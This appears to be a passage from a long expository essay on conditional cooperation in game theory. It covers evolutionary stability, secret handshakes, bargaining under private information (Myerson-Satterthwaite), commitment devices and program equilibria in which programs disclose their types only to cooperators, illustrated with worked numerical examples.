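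Adding altruists to a self-interested population undermines protection, which stops being stable once authors who care only about total welfare make up about 11% of the population.

These calculations assume that each author chooses independently, taking everyone else's choices as given. Glass also tries the assumption from functional decision theory that agents who reason in the same way should treat their choices as a single decision. Altruistic authors then form a bloc without communicating. Glass assigns the bloc one strategy, lets the other authors settle on their best responses, and measures the entire population's welfare.

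The coalition came first at every bloc size from 5% to 50% of the population, with Mirror and Chivalry almost tied with it. Generous came eighth out of nine, ahead of only Selfish. Self-interested authors have more reason to choose exploitative strategies against a bloc that gives unconditionally than against one that gives conditionally. Conditional cooperator did worse as its bloc grew, because self-interested authors responded by choosing Chivalry.

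Glass takes the similar results of the two methods as evidence that conditional altruism is best regardless of the decision theory used. That is reasonable for this game, where players read each other's strategies. But the methods can give different results when agents can't observe each other. Suppose a bloc makes up a share *m* of the population and everyone else defects. With the standard payoffs, each member earns 2*m* if the bloc cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better when *m* is more than half. An agent that chooses alone would defect whatever *m* is.

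### Drift and the return of defectors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* calls a strategy evolutionarily stable if no newcomer can invade a population in which almost everyone follows it. FairBot nearly meets this definition. In a population of FairBots, DefectBots earn 1 while FairBots earn 2, so DefectBots can't spread. But CooperateBots also earn 2, so their share can rise by chance, a process called drift.

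Suppose CooperateBots drift up to a share *x* and a few DefectBots appear. The DefectBots average 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*, which is more than 2 once *x* is above one-half. They then spread by exploiting CooperateBots, whose numbers fall. If enough FairBots survive, they recover, because without CooperateBots a DefectBot again earns only 1. In a small population, the FairBots may die out first. With Glass's payoffs, Selfish can start to spread only when unconditional cooperators exceed about 80% of a population of mutually sharing strategies, because mutual sharing is worth so much more than mutual taking.

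The coalition stops this drift by putting unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage even when no defectors are around. PrudentBot does the same among programs by exploiting CooperateBots. This partly supports Danielson's case for exploiting unconditional cooperators, because tolerating them can weaken the whole population's defences. A population that relies on chivalry leaves them in place, so it can still drift.

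### The secret handshake

Cooperation can also return to a population of defectors. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined newcomers that carry a costless signal, which he called the secret handshake. They cooperate with anyone who shows the same signal and defect against everyone else. With the standard payoffs, they earn 1 from the defectors and 2 from each other. If their share of the population is *s*, they average 1 + *s*, while ordinary defectors still earn 1, so the newcomers spread.

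Robson found that the improvement is only temporary in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because an impostor can give the signal and then defect, earning 3 from each handshaker. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) found that impostors then replace the handshakers, newcomers with a different handshake invade the impostors, and the cycle repeats. When new types are extremely rare, the population cooperates about half the time on average. In their simulations, where new types appeared more often, cooperation could last for long periods.

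*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) reviews two ways the first step can also fail. The defectors may already be using every available signal, so newcomers have no unused signal by which to recognise each other. Or the defectors may respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that leaves newcomers with lower payoffs than the defectors get.

*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* reports that strategies trained by simulated evolution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to recognise their own copies by defecting at a chosen point early in the match. When actions are the only signals, such a handshake can lower a player's score, because some opponents punish a single defection for the rest of the game.

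Tennenholtz's exact-copy program also uses a handshake, but impostors can't fake it because the signal is the program's entire text. The Wiseman and Yilankaya cycle needs a signal that players can copy without also copying the behaviour it indicates, as Multicore did in *The Darwin Game*.

### Learning about partners by watching them

Agents that can't read each other's code may still learn from past behaviour. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), strangers play a prisoner's dilemma after seeing a few of each other's earlier actions. A small fraction of the population follows fixed rules whatever the payoffs, and this is enough to break several mechanisms that earlier theories relied on.

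Whether players can sustain cooperation depends on whether defection gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. If it gains more against a defector, players can sustain cooperation as long as they see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and defect if they see two or more. Neither theorem covers the standard payoffs, under which defection gains 1 point in both cases.

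In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that infers what its partners value from how they behave. It adds *b* times its partner's payoff to its own, where *b* is the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With the standard payoffs, the agent gives up 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 2, which the agent values at 2*b*, so it cooperates when *b* is above one-half. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent gives up 1 point to provide 3, so *b* only has to exceed one-third. The agent starts with *b* at 0.5, which the researchers chose to encourage early cooperation.

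After each action, the agent updates *b* by Bayes' rule, taking into account what its partner could have believed at the time. If Alice refuses to give to Bob in their first exchange, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she refuses only after Bob has refused her, she may be selfish or reciprocating, and Bob's belief changes less.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played randomly generated games, so that no two decisions were alike. Each population mixed Bayesian Reciprocators with selfish agents and unconditional altruists. Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when each pair played at least three games, and selfish agents were the most common when pairs played fewer. When pairs played nine games, the Reciprocators remained the most common as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

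Agents that met only once could still cooperate if others watched. Observers also learned faster to tell altruists from Reciprocators, because altruists kept giving to agents already known to be selfish. But selfish agents did best when few interactions were visible, and also when all were visible but observers misperceived at least 7.5% of them.

An agent that never interacts with its counterpart or observes it has no evidence for updating its beliefs, so a Bayesian Reciprocator in that position would keep its initial *b*. With the standard payoffs, it would cooperate with every possible counterpart if *b* started above one-half and with none if *b* started below. If it cooperated with a selfish counterpart, it would lose 1 point and never find out, so its initial belief would need some basis other than observation.

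## Conditional commitments when payoffs are private

Tennenholtz's result assumes that players know each other's payoffs, but even reading a program's code may not reveal them. When payoffs are private, a player may gain by misrepresenting its own, which can prevent worthwhile deals even between players who keep every agreement.

### A buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. The buyer knows its own value for the object, and the seller knows its own cost of giving the object up, but each has only a probability distribution for the other's figure. An efficient arrangement would transfer the object whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

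Their theorem rules this out under fairly general conditions. Suppose the cost and the value are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. Then any efficient arrangement that is incentive compatible and gives every type an expected gain of at least zero needs an outside subsidy.

The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a referee could ask both traders for their figures and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a trader lied, the referee would play the strategy of a trader with a different figure. The trader could have used that strategy in the original game and had no reason to, so it has no reason to lie to the referee. Honest reporting to a referee can therefore achieve anything that bargaining can.

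If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, efficient trade would create an average gain of 1/6 per meeting. A buyer with value *v* would get the object with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend that its value was *v*. It would pay the same and get the object just as often, but the object would be worth slightly more to it.

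Buyers will therefore report their values honestly only if their expected gain rises with *v* at a rate of *v*, which makes it at least *v*²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that is 1/6. By the same argument, sellers must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together the traders must receive at least 1/3, but trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so an efficient arrangement needs a subsidy of at least 1/6.

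Skipping the least valuable trades closes the gap. If trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least *c*, the average gain is (1 − *c*)²(1 + 2*c*)/6, and the traders must receive (1 − *c*)³/3 to be honest.

| Smallest difference at which they trade | Gain created | Gain the traders must receive | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 100% |
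| 1/8 | 0.160 | 0.223 | 96% |
| 1/4 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 84% |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 50% |

The two amounts are equal when *c* is 1/4, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other kind of rule does better. The gain is then 9/64, or 27/32 of the possible 1/6. Only 9/32 of meetings end in a trade, when half of them should, but the missed trades are worth the least. The last row of the table shows the rule that a profit-seeking broker who keeps the difference between the two amounts would choose.

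A simple game reaches this optimum. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them 0.2 in total.

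The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Shared ownership can also make efficient trade possible. In an example from Ohio State University lecture notes, two people each own half of the object, with values between 0 and 1 as before. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. This is efficient because sellers want to overstate their values, buyers want to understate them, and neither owner knows in advance which role they will have.

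### Devices that respond to other devices

No promise is broken in the failed sale, so a better way of making promises may not prevent it. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much conditional promises can achieve when payoffs are known. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects the player's action based on the device the counterpart chose. One example is a program that reads the text of the counterpart's program.

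Hiring a lawyer can also serve as a conditional commitment. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching.

Each device responds to the other device rather than to the action that device takes. This avoids the contradiction that arises when a program that copies its counterpart's move meets one that does the opposite of its counterpart's move.

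For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues constructed a single set of commitment devices that supports every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its punishment payoff, the same minimum as in Tennenholtz's result. Players can always choose to act without a commitment.

Feasible outcomes include lotteries over pairs of actions, which Tennenholtz's programs could not always produce. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. Each earns 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player earns 10 and the other earns 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would earn each player 5 on average, but programs that randomise separately can average at most 3.125 each, by fighting five-eighths of the time.

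The devices run a joint lottery without a third party. Each one names the agreed lottery and submits a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks its number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, whatever the other player submits. If the devices name different lotteries, each player carries out a punishment.

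With the standard payoffs, the theorem supports mutual cooperation, but also mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. For example, a lottery that is equally likely to produce mutual cooperation or the first player exploiting the second gives them average payoffs of 2.5 and 1, respectively. The devices work only if both players name the same lottery, and Kalai and colleagues found it hard to imagine players doing this without talking to each other.

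### Adding private types

A player's choice of commitment device can also convey private information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places and takes two people to dig up. One player lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. The players can't talk, and without devices they find the treasure at most two-thirds of the time.

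Each player can now choose between a stubborn device, which stays at home, and a flexible one. The flexible device goes to the counterpart's home if the counterpart's device is stubborn, and to the third place if the counterpart's device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if they know that the treasure is at their own home, and the flexible one otherwise, so the players always meet in the right place. Both players want the same thing here, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

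Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, determined what such devices can achieve in general if players choose them after learning their own types. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, define these conditions in terms of a plan that assigns actions, or a lottery over actions, to every combination of types:

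- Payoffs are feasible if some plan produces them, given each type's beliefs about the other types.
- They are incentive compatible if no type would expect more from being treated as a different type while everyone else is honest.
- They are interim individually rational if the other players have a punishment that would leave every type of the punished player with no more than the plan gives it. The punishers don't know that player's type, so one punishment has to work against all its types. It can depend on the punishers' own types, which the punished player doesn't know either.

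As in Harsanyi's main model, the players share a prior over types.

The earlier example with trading and self-sufficient agents meets all three conditions. In one plan, two trading agents cooperate with each other and every other pair defects. A trading agent has a trading counterpart with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points, compared with 1 if it posed as self-sufficient. A self-sufficient agent gets 1 by being honest. If it posed as a trading agent, it would have to cooperate with the trading agents it met, and its average would fall to 0.8. Defection limits both types to 1 point, so it works as the punishment.

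In this case the devices can be very simple. Trading agents submit the exact-copy program and self-sufficient agents submit DefectBot. Without devices, both types would defect. Private information does no harm here because neither type gains by pretending to be the other.

### Why the sale still fails

Buyers gain by pretending to have lower values. Suppose the traders tried to reach full efficiency with devices, each labeled with its owner's cost or value. The devices trade at the price halfway between the two labels whenever the buyer's label is higher than the seller's, and they do not trade with any device that is not on the agreed list.

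If everyone else is honest, a buyer with a value of 0.8 expects to gain 0.16 by submitting the device labelled 0.8. If it submits the one labelled 0.6 instead, it misses some trades but pays less in the others, and its expected gain rises to 0.21. The seller's device can't detect or punish this lie, even if it reads the buyer's code perfectly, because a buyer whose value really is 0.6 would submit exactly the same code.

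Forges's theorem therefore still requires incentive compatibility. DiGiovanni and Clifton add the possibility that devices can verify their owners' types, which removes this requirement. In the sale, the harshest punishment is a refusal to trade, which leaves a trader with a gain of zero. Forges's conditions are then equivalent to those Myerson and Satterthwaite imposed, so conditional commitments can't raise the traders' share of the possible gains above 27/32. The traders can reach that share by using devices that name prices according to the equilibrium formulas.

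Commitment devices therefore solve the prisoner's dilemma, where the players are tempted to defect, but not the failed sale, where the parties are tempted to misreport their values. An agent facing counterparts with varied values may have both problems at once. Even if it writes a program that none of them can exploit, it can still lose deals because they understate what they would gain.

Repeated play, the other standard way to sustain cooperation, can support the same outcomes as conditional commitments when payoffs are known, but may support fewer when payoffs are private. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, studied endlessly repeated games in which future payoffs count as much as present ones, each player's payoff depends only on its own type, and the harshest punishment is the same for every type. Every equilibrium payoff of such a game meets Forges's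 three conditions, but some payoffs that meet the conditions are not equilibrium payoffs. Some repeated games about contributing to a public good have no equilibrium.

### Contracts written in a fixed language

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, reached a less favourable result for private information than Forges did, partly because they objected to how other theorists chose the available devices. In an earlier draft (2009), they argue that it proves little to allow a "reciprocal contract", define it as one that cooperates only with itself, and then announce that cooperation is an equilibrium. They also object that such a contract, like the exact-copy program, defects against equivalent programs that are written differently.

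Private types make this worse. When different types of counterpart would choose different devices, a device has to recognise the text of each one, and it treats any type its author left out as a deviator.

Peters and Szentes let players write any contract that a fixed formal language of arithmetic can express. Every text in the language has its own code number, and a contract is a rule that turns the code number of the counterpart's contract into a set of actions from which the player later chooses.

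To cooperate with its own copy, a contract has to refer to its own number. Writing the number into the text doesn't generally work, because that changes the text and therefore the number. Peters and Szentes start from a template with a blank in it. If the blank contains the number *x*, the contract cooperates only with the text produced by writing *x* in the blank of template number *x*. They then fill the blank with the template's own number, so the contract cooperates only with the template that has its own number in the blank, which is the contract itself.

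This answers the complaint about convenient lists, but the contracts in their proofs still match exact texts. Their language can also express a contract that cooperates with every text that defines a given function. No program could always work out what such a contract requires, because no program can always tell whether two texts define the same function. FairBot avoids part of this problem by searching for a proof of cooperation instead.

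### When a contract reveals too much

Peters and Szentes also obtained a folk theorem for known payoffs. When players have private information, their contracts can support fewer outcomes than a trusted mediator who hears everyone's type in confidence and then tells each player what to do. They could prove this because they specified every contract a player might write, including the ones a deviator might use.

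One of their examples has an informed player with two equally likely types and an uninformed player with only one. The informed player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Informed player's type and action | Uninformed player picks left | Uninformed player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, up | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Type 1, down | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| Type 2, up | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| Type 2, down | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

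A mediator could get each player 3 points by arranging up and left for type 1, and down and right for type 2. The informed player would report its type honestly, since a lie would earn it 2 instead of 3. The uninformed player would take part, since it earns only 2.5 if they play without the mediator.

With contracts, the uninformed player can match its action to the type only by reading the informed player's contract, so that contract has to reveal the type. The uninformed player could then submit a contract that leaves both its actions open, read the other contract and pick whichever action earns it more. Suppose it learns that it faces type 1, and the informed player punishes it by choosing up with probability π. Playing left then earns it 4 − π, and playing right earns it 5π − 1. The punishment is harshest at π = 5/6, but the uninformed player still earns about 3.17 points, more than the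 3 it gets by cooperating, so the arrangement fails.

If the uninformed player did not know the type, the informed player could punish it much more severely. Type 1 would choose down and type 2 would choose up, and the uninformed player's payoff would average 1.5 whatever it did. The mediator's outcome therefore meets Forges's three conditions even though these contracts can't support it.

The two results differ because they allow different devices. Celik and Peters (2014) note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges, like Kalai and colleagues, restricts the devices to avoid an infinite regress. A restricted set can leave out devices that would exploit what they read. If an agent's counterparts can write any device they like, the smaller set of outcomes is safer to plan for.

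Peters and Szentes prove that their contracts support every outcome the mediator could when types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on its own type and everyone's actions. In that case, a punishment can be equally severe whatever the deviator has learned. The buyer and seller meet these conditions, although the proof assumes a finite number of types, so it covers values that vary in small steps, not continuously. The contracts also match the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma between trading and self-sufficient agents, even though their types are correlated, because defection holds a trading agent to 1 point whether or not it knows whom it faces.

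In all these results, players can commit to punishments they might not want to carry out. Celik and Peters drop this assumption. In their model, a contract binds the players only if everyone agrees to it, and otherwise each player does whatever is best for it at that point. For example, a firm can't threaten to cut its price to zero if a rival stays out of a cartel.

When punishments can't be enforced, revealing information can help cooperation. A firm that refuses to join learns something about its rivals' costs from their offers, and competing with that knowledge can leave it worse off on average than competing under its original beliefs. Contracts can therefore support some outcomes that a mediator who also can't enforce punishments could not. The prisoner's dilemma and the sale don't depend on enforced punishments, because a player with no agreement would defect or decline to trade anyway.

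## Programs that reveal their values only to cooperators

A buyer can gain by understating how much it values an item only if nobody can check. Proving the value would remove this incentive, but the proof can also expose other information that the counterpart could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton were the first to study program equilibrium under private information. They let programs prove their types, meaning their private information, to some counterparts and withhold them from others, depending on what the counterparts' programs do.

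### A war that an inspection could prevent

In the main example, two countries dispute territory worth 1 point. Country A proposes a split, and country B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Suppose B would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B's army has a 25% chance of being strong.

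A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.2. A strong B needs at least 0.6. If A offers 0.6, it is sure to avoid war and keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, and A then expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The low offer averages 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so A makes it, and every dispute with a strong B ends in a war that leaves the two countries with 0.2 less between them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general condition. With these numbers, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two-thirds.

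A strong B could prevent the war by letting A's inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. A surprise attack on the weak point would gain A 0.05 and cost B 0.15, while an attack on the other place would cost A 0.1. A would not attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection, A would offer B 0.6 and then attack the weak point. That would leave B with 0.45, so B does better by refusing the inspection and fighting.

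The countries can avoid war if B allows the inspection only on two conditions. A must commit to giving B a share equal to B's chance of winning, and it must commit to leaving the weak point alone. When B is strong, the three possibilities compare as follows:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, then war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Inspection with both commitments | 0.3 | 0.7 |

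The conditional commitments in Forges's theorem can't support this deal, because it isn't incentive compatible. A weak B would get 0.3, but could get 0.7 by passing as strong. Offering both types the same split doesn't work either. A strong B would rather fight than accept less than 0.6, which leaves A at most 0.4, and A would rather fight both types and earn 0.5 on average.

B stays silent because an inspection would expose its weak point. If B had no weak point, it would always prove its strength when strong, and A would conclude that any country refusing an inspection was weak. Economists call this unravelling. The same would happen if B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, so in either case B would not need to attach conditions.

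The option to disclose only part of a type doesn't always help, though. In another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and the tougher they are, the higher they camp. An invader wants to land its paratroopers close to the warriors, while the village wants them to land high up, far from its houses. The village can prove as much or as little as it likes about the camp's position. In equilibrium, villages with low camps still prove nothing, because the proof would bring the paratroopers closer to the houses. The invader and these villages always fight, even though in some cases both sides would have preferred a split.

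### Disclosing only to the agreed device

DiGiovanni and Clifton add disclosure to the commitment devices that Forges studied. Each player learns its type and then chooses a device with two parts. One part determines which other players learn its type, and the other selects its action. Both can depend on the devices the other players chose. A player can withhold its type but can't prove a false one.

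With these devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. To support a plan that meets these two conditions, all players use a device with three rules:

- Disclose the player's type to everyone who uses the agreed device, and to nobody else.
- If everyone uses the agreed device, carry out the player's part of the plan for the disclosed types.
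- If one player uses a different device, carry out the agreed punishment against that player.

If everyone complies, all the types are disclosed, so each device has the information it needs to carry out the plan.

Suppose one player switches to another device. The others still disclose their types to each other, so they can use a punishment that depends on those types. The deviator doesn't see these types and has to choose its action using only its posterior. Because the plan is interim individually rational, some punishment of this kind works against every type of deviator, so no type gains by switching.

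Incentive compatibility is no longer necessary because a player can't use the agreed device and also misstate its type. A weak B may want the share a strong B gets, but it can't get that share without showing inspectors an army it doesn't have. If it submits a device that doesn't disclose its type, it faces the punishment.

The theorem also rules out all other payoffs. If a plan is not interim individually rational, some type could earn more, whatever the others do, by submitting a device that ignores them and takes that type's best action.

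These devices make the sale between the buyer and the seller fully efficient. If the traders agree on a price halfway between their values, a buyer can no longer gain by posing as one with a lower value, because the agreed device proves the buyer's true value and a buyer who uses any other device gets no trade. The traders can obtain the whole average gain of 1/6, instead of 27/32 of it.

Selective disclosure also helps in Peters and Szentes's game, where one player is informed and the other is not. Peters and Szentes's contracts failed there because a deviator could read the informed player's type. If the informed player discloses its type only to the agreed device, a deviator can't learn it and averages 1.5 points, so the players can reach the mediator's outcome of 3 points each without a mediator.

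Another example is an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. Each firm's value for the prize is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value even though it could. Each bids half the square of its value and earns 1/6 on average. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing, which raises each firm's average earnings to almost 1/3.

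None of this guarantees cooperation. War remains an equilibrium in the first example, just as mutual defection does in program games, because both countries can submit devices that ignore each other and disclose nothing.

### Simulating instead of matching devices

The device in the proof recognises only the agreed device, so it punishes a player who uses a different device even if that device would have made the same choices. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program has the same weakness. To avoid this problem, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that responds to what the other programs do. They started from Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move.

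If ε is 0.01, DefectBot earns 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 against Oesterheld's program, while an opponent that cooperates earns 2. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is a best reply when ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the program also cooperates with FairBot. A program that sometimes cooperates with DefectBot fails PrudentBot's original test, but PrudentBot cooperates with Oesterheld's program if the test is changed to require only that the counterpart defect against DefectBot with high enough probability.

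Two copies of Oesterheld's program simulate each other (1 − ε)/ε times on average, or 99 times when ε is 0.01. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) suggested that these repeated simulations were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but pointed out that a program could recognise the pattern in advance and skip them.

With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program simulates the other two unless it stops first, which it does with probability ε. Each simulation therefore starts 2 × (1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solved this for games with known payoffs by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also proved that without shared randomness, programs that simulate each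 other can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Two kinds of call

DiGiovanni and Clifton's program is called ε-GroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". Other programs can run it with an action call, which returns an action, or a disclosure call, which returns the list of players who will learn its type. A program counts as cooperating only if it discloses its type and plays its part of the agreed plan.

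An action call normally works as follows:

1. It makes a disclosure call to each of the other programs and punishes if any of them withholds its type.
2. If they all disclose, it makes an action call to each of them.
3. It plays its part of the plan if they all play theirs, and punishes otherwise.

A disclosure call makes both kinds of call to the other programs. If they all disclose their types and play their parts, it discloses to all of them. Otherwise it discloses only to programs that disclose to it and join in the punishment, because punishers may need to know each other's types.

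Each call starts at least two more, so even with two players the number of calls roughly doubles at each level of simulation. If each call drew its own random number to decide whether to stop, a huge number of calls would have to stop at the same level. Instead, a shared signal provides one random number between 0 and 1 for each level. Each call receives the numbers for its own level and the next, but not its depth. Depth is hidden because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

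When the number for a level is below ε, disclosure calls at that level disclose without checking anything. When two consecutive levels have numbers below ε, action calls at the first level can also finish. They check only whether the other programs disclose immediately, which copies of the program do, and then play their parts of the plan. Calls one level earlier detect this cooperation and cooperate too, and this repeats at each earlier level back to the real game, so copies of the program always carry out the plan.

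Two low numbers in a row are certain to appear eventually, but with ε at 0.01 this takes about 10,000 levels on average. The number of calls doubles at every level, so no computer could make them all. A practical version would have to store each level's results and reuse them. This should work because all calls of the same kind to the same copy give the same result at a given level.

### How much a deviator can gain

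A deviator can gain only when the number for the first or second level is below ε. Both numbers are at least ε with probability (1 − ε)². In that case the other programs detect any departure from the plan and punish it, so the deviator gets no more than the plan would have given it. In all other cases it gets at most *u*, the highest payoff in the game. From this, DiGiovanni and Clifton derive an upper limit on the expected gain from deviating:

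δ = *u*((1 − ε)^(−2) − 1).

When ε is 0.01, (0.99)^(−2) is about 1.0203, so δ is about 2% of *u*. With the standard payoffs, *u* is 3 and δ is about 0.061 points. The result is therefore an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than δ by changing its program.

| ε | Limit on the gain, standard payoffs | Average levels until two low numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 110 |
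| 0.01 | 0.061 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 1,001,000 |

The actual gain may be much smaller than δ. If the plan is mutual cooperation, the same reasoning limits the gain to (1 − 0.9801) × (3 − 2), or about 0.02 points when ε is 0.01. A program can still gain by always disclosing its type and cooperating unless the number for its own level is below ε. ε-GroundedFairSIRBot checks a simulated action only when the number for that simulation's level is at least ε, so it never detects the defection. The deviating program earns 3 instead of 2 in 1% of games, for an average gain of 0.01. It can use the same shared signal that makes the simulations end to determine when defecting is safe. Oesterheld's original program doesn't have this problem, because its opponent doesn't have access to its random draw.

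By accepting this small loss, ε-GroundedFairSIRBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself. It occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated, because when the next level's number is low, it cuts off any disclosure call that tries to run another program. Its counterparts must also use the same plan. When B is strong, any share for B between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both countries at least as well off as war, but programs that require different shares would punish each other. The programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) can likewise move from a default outcome to a better one only if they all propose the same improvement.

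### Readable code and private types

An agent that shows its source code may reveal its private information before deciding to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, so that the agent can show the rest of its code. They also suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions they chose and the private information they had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

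A similar idea could help an inventor who can't show an investor an invention without risking that the investor will copy it. As *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes, a person who has inspected information can't "unknow" it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents inspect the invention inside secure hardware. If the agents agree on a deal, the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment together, according to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). If they don't agree, the investor learns nothing.

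*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different developers may build incompatible commitment systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton had already raised the compatibility problem, noting that independently trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard rather than a description of existing systems.

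### What disclosure leaves unknown

The theorem assumes a fixed set of players, a common prior, readable programs and verifiable types. Of the four things an acausal trader may not know, disclosure removes two:

| What the agent does not know | How the result deals with it |
|---|---|
| Whether the counterpart exists | Assumes that the players are fixed and known |
| What the counterpart values | The counterpart discloses it |
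| What the counterpart can do | The counterpart discloses it |
| How the counterpart decides | Assumes that its program is readable |

Disclosure removes uncertainty about values and abilities only between players who comply. A deviator's type can stay hidden, but the punishment works even if the other players don't know that type.

Verification is probably the hardest assumption to meet. Inspectors can count soldiers, but a buyer's value for an object may leave no physical evidence, and the program the buyer submits need not reveal it either. The secure box helps if the agent is itself a program whose values are in the code that the copies inspect, but it helps less if the agent is bargaining for someone else, whose values are not in that code.

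The common prior matters less in the war example because the deal gives each country 0.1 more than war would, whatever the strength of B's army. Both countries would accept it even if they disagreed about how likely B's army was to be strong. A common prior matters more when a plan makes some types lose in some meetings and gain in others, because players with different priors may disagree about whether the plan is worth joining.

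### Disclosure without contact

Disclosure requires one agent to send information to another, which agents with no contact can't do. Each could simulate the other's program instead, but it would have to specify the other's type first. Suppose a trading agent thinks its counterpart is a trading agent with probability 0.8 and self-sufficient otherwise. Whichever type it simulates, the simulated program discloses that type. Even if the simulation is perfectly accurate, it doesn't show which type really exists, so the agent's posterior probability that its counterpart is a trading agent is still 0.8.

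The shared signal is also a problem for agents in separate universes. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players without a trusted third party could all use the same natural source of randomness, but these agents can't observe the same natural event.

An agent might be able to model its counterpart well enough to work out its actual type without disclosure. The counterpart then could not withhold its type from an agent that planned to defect. In the war example, if A could locate B's weak point by simulation, A could attack without an inspection, and B could no longer demand a commitment in return for access.

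## Acting on a prior alone

An agent that has no contact with its counterpart can't read the counterpart's code or receive proof of its type, so it has only a belief about which counterparts might exist. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens to conditional cooperation as the available information decreases towards that point. In their model, each program receives a belief about the counterpart's program instead of the program itself.

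### Programs that receive a belief

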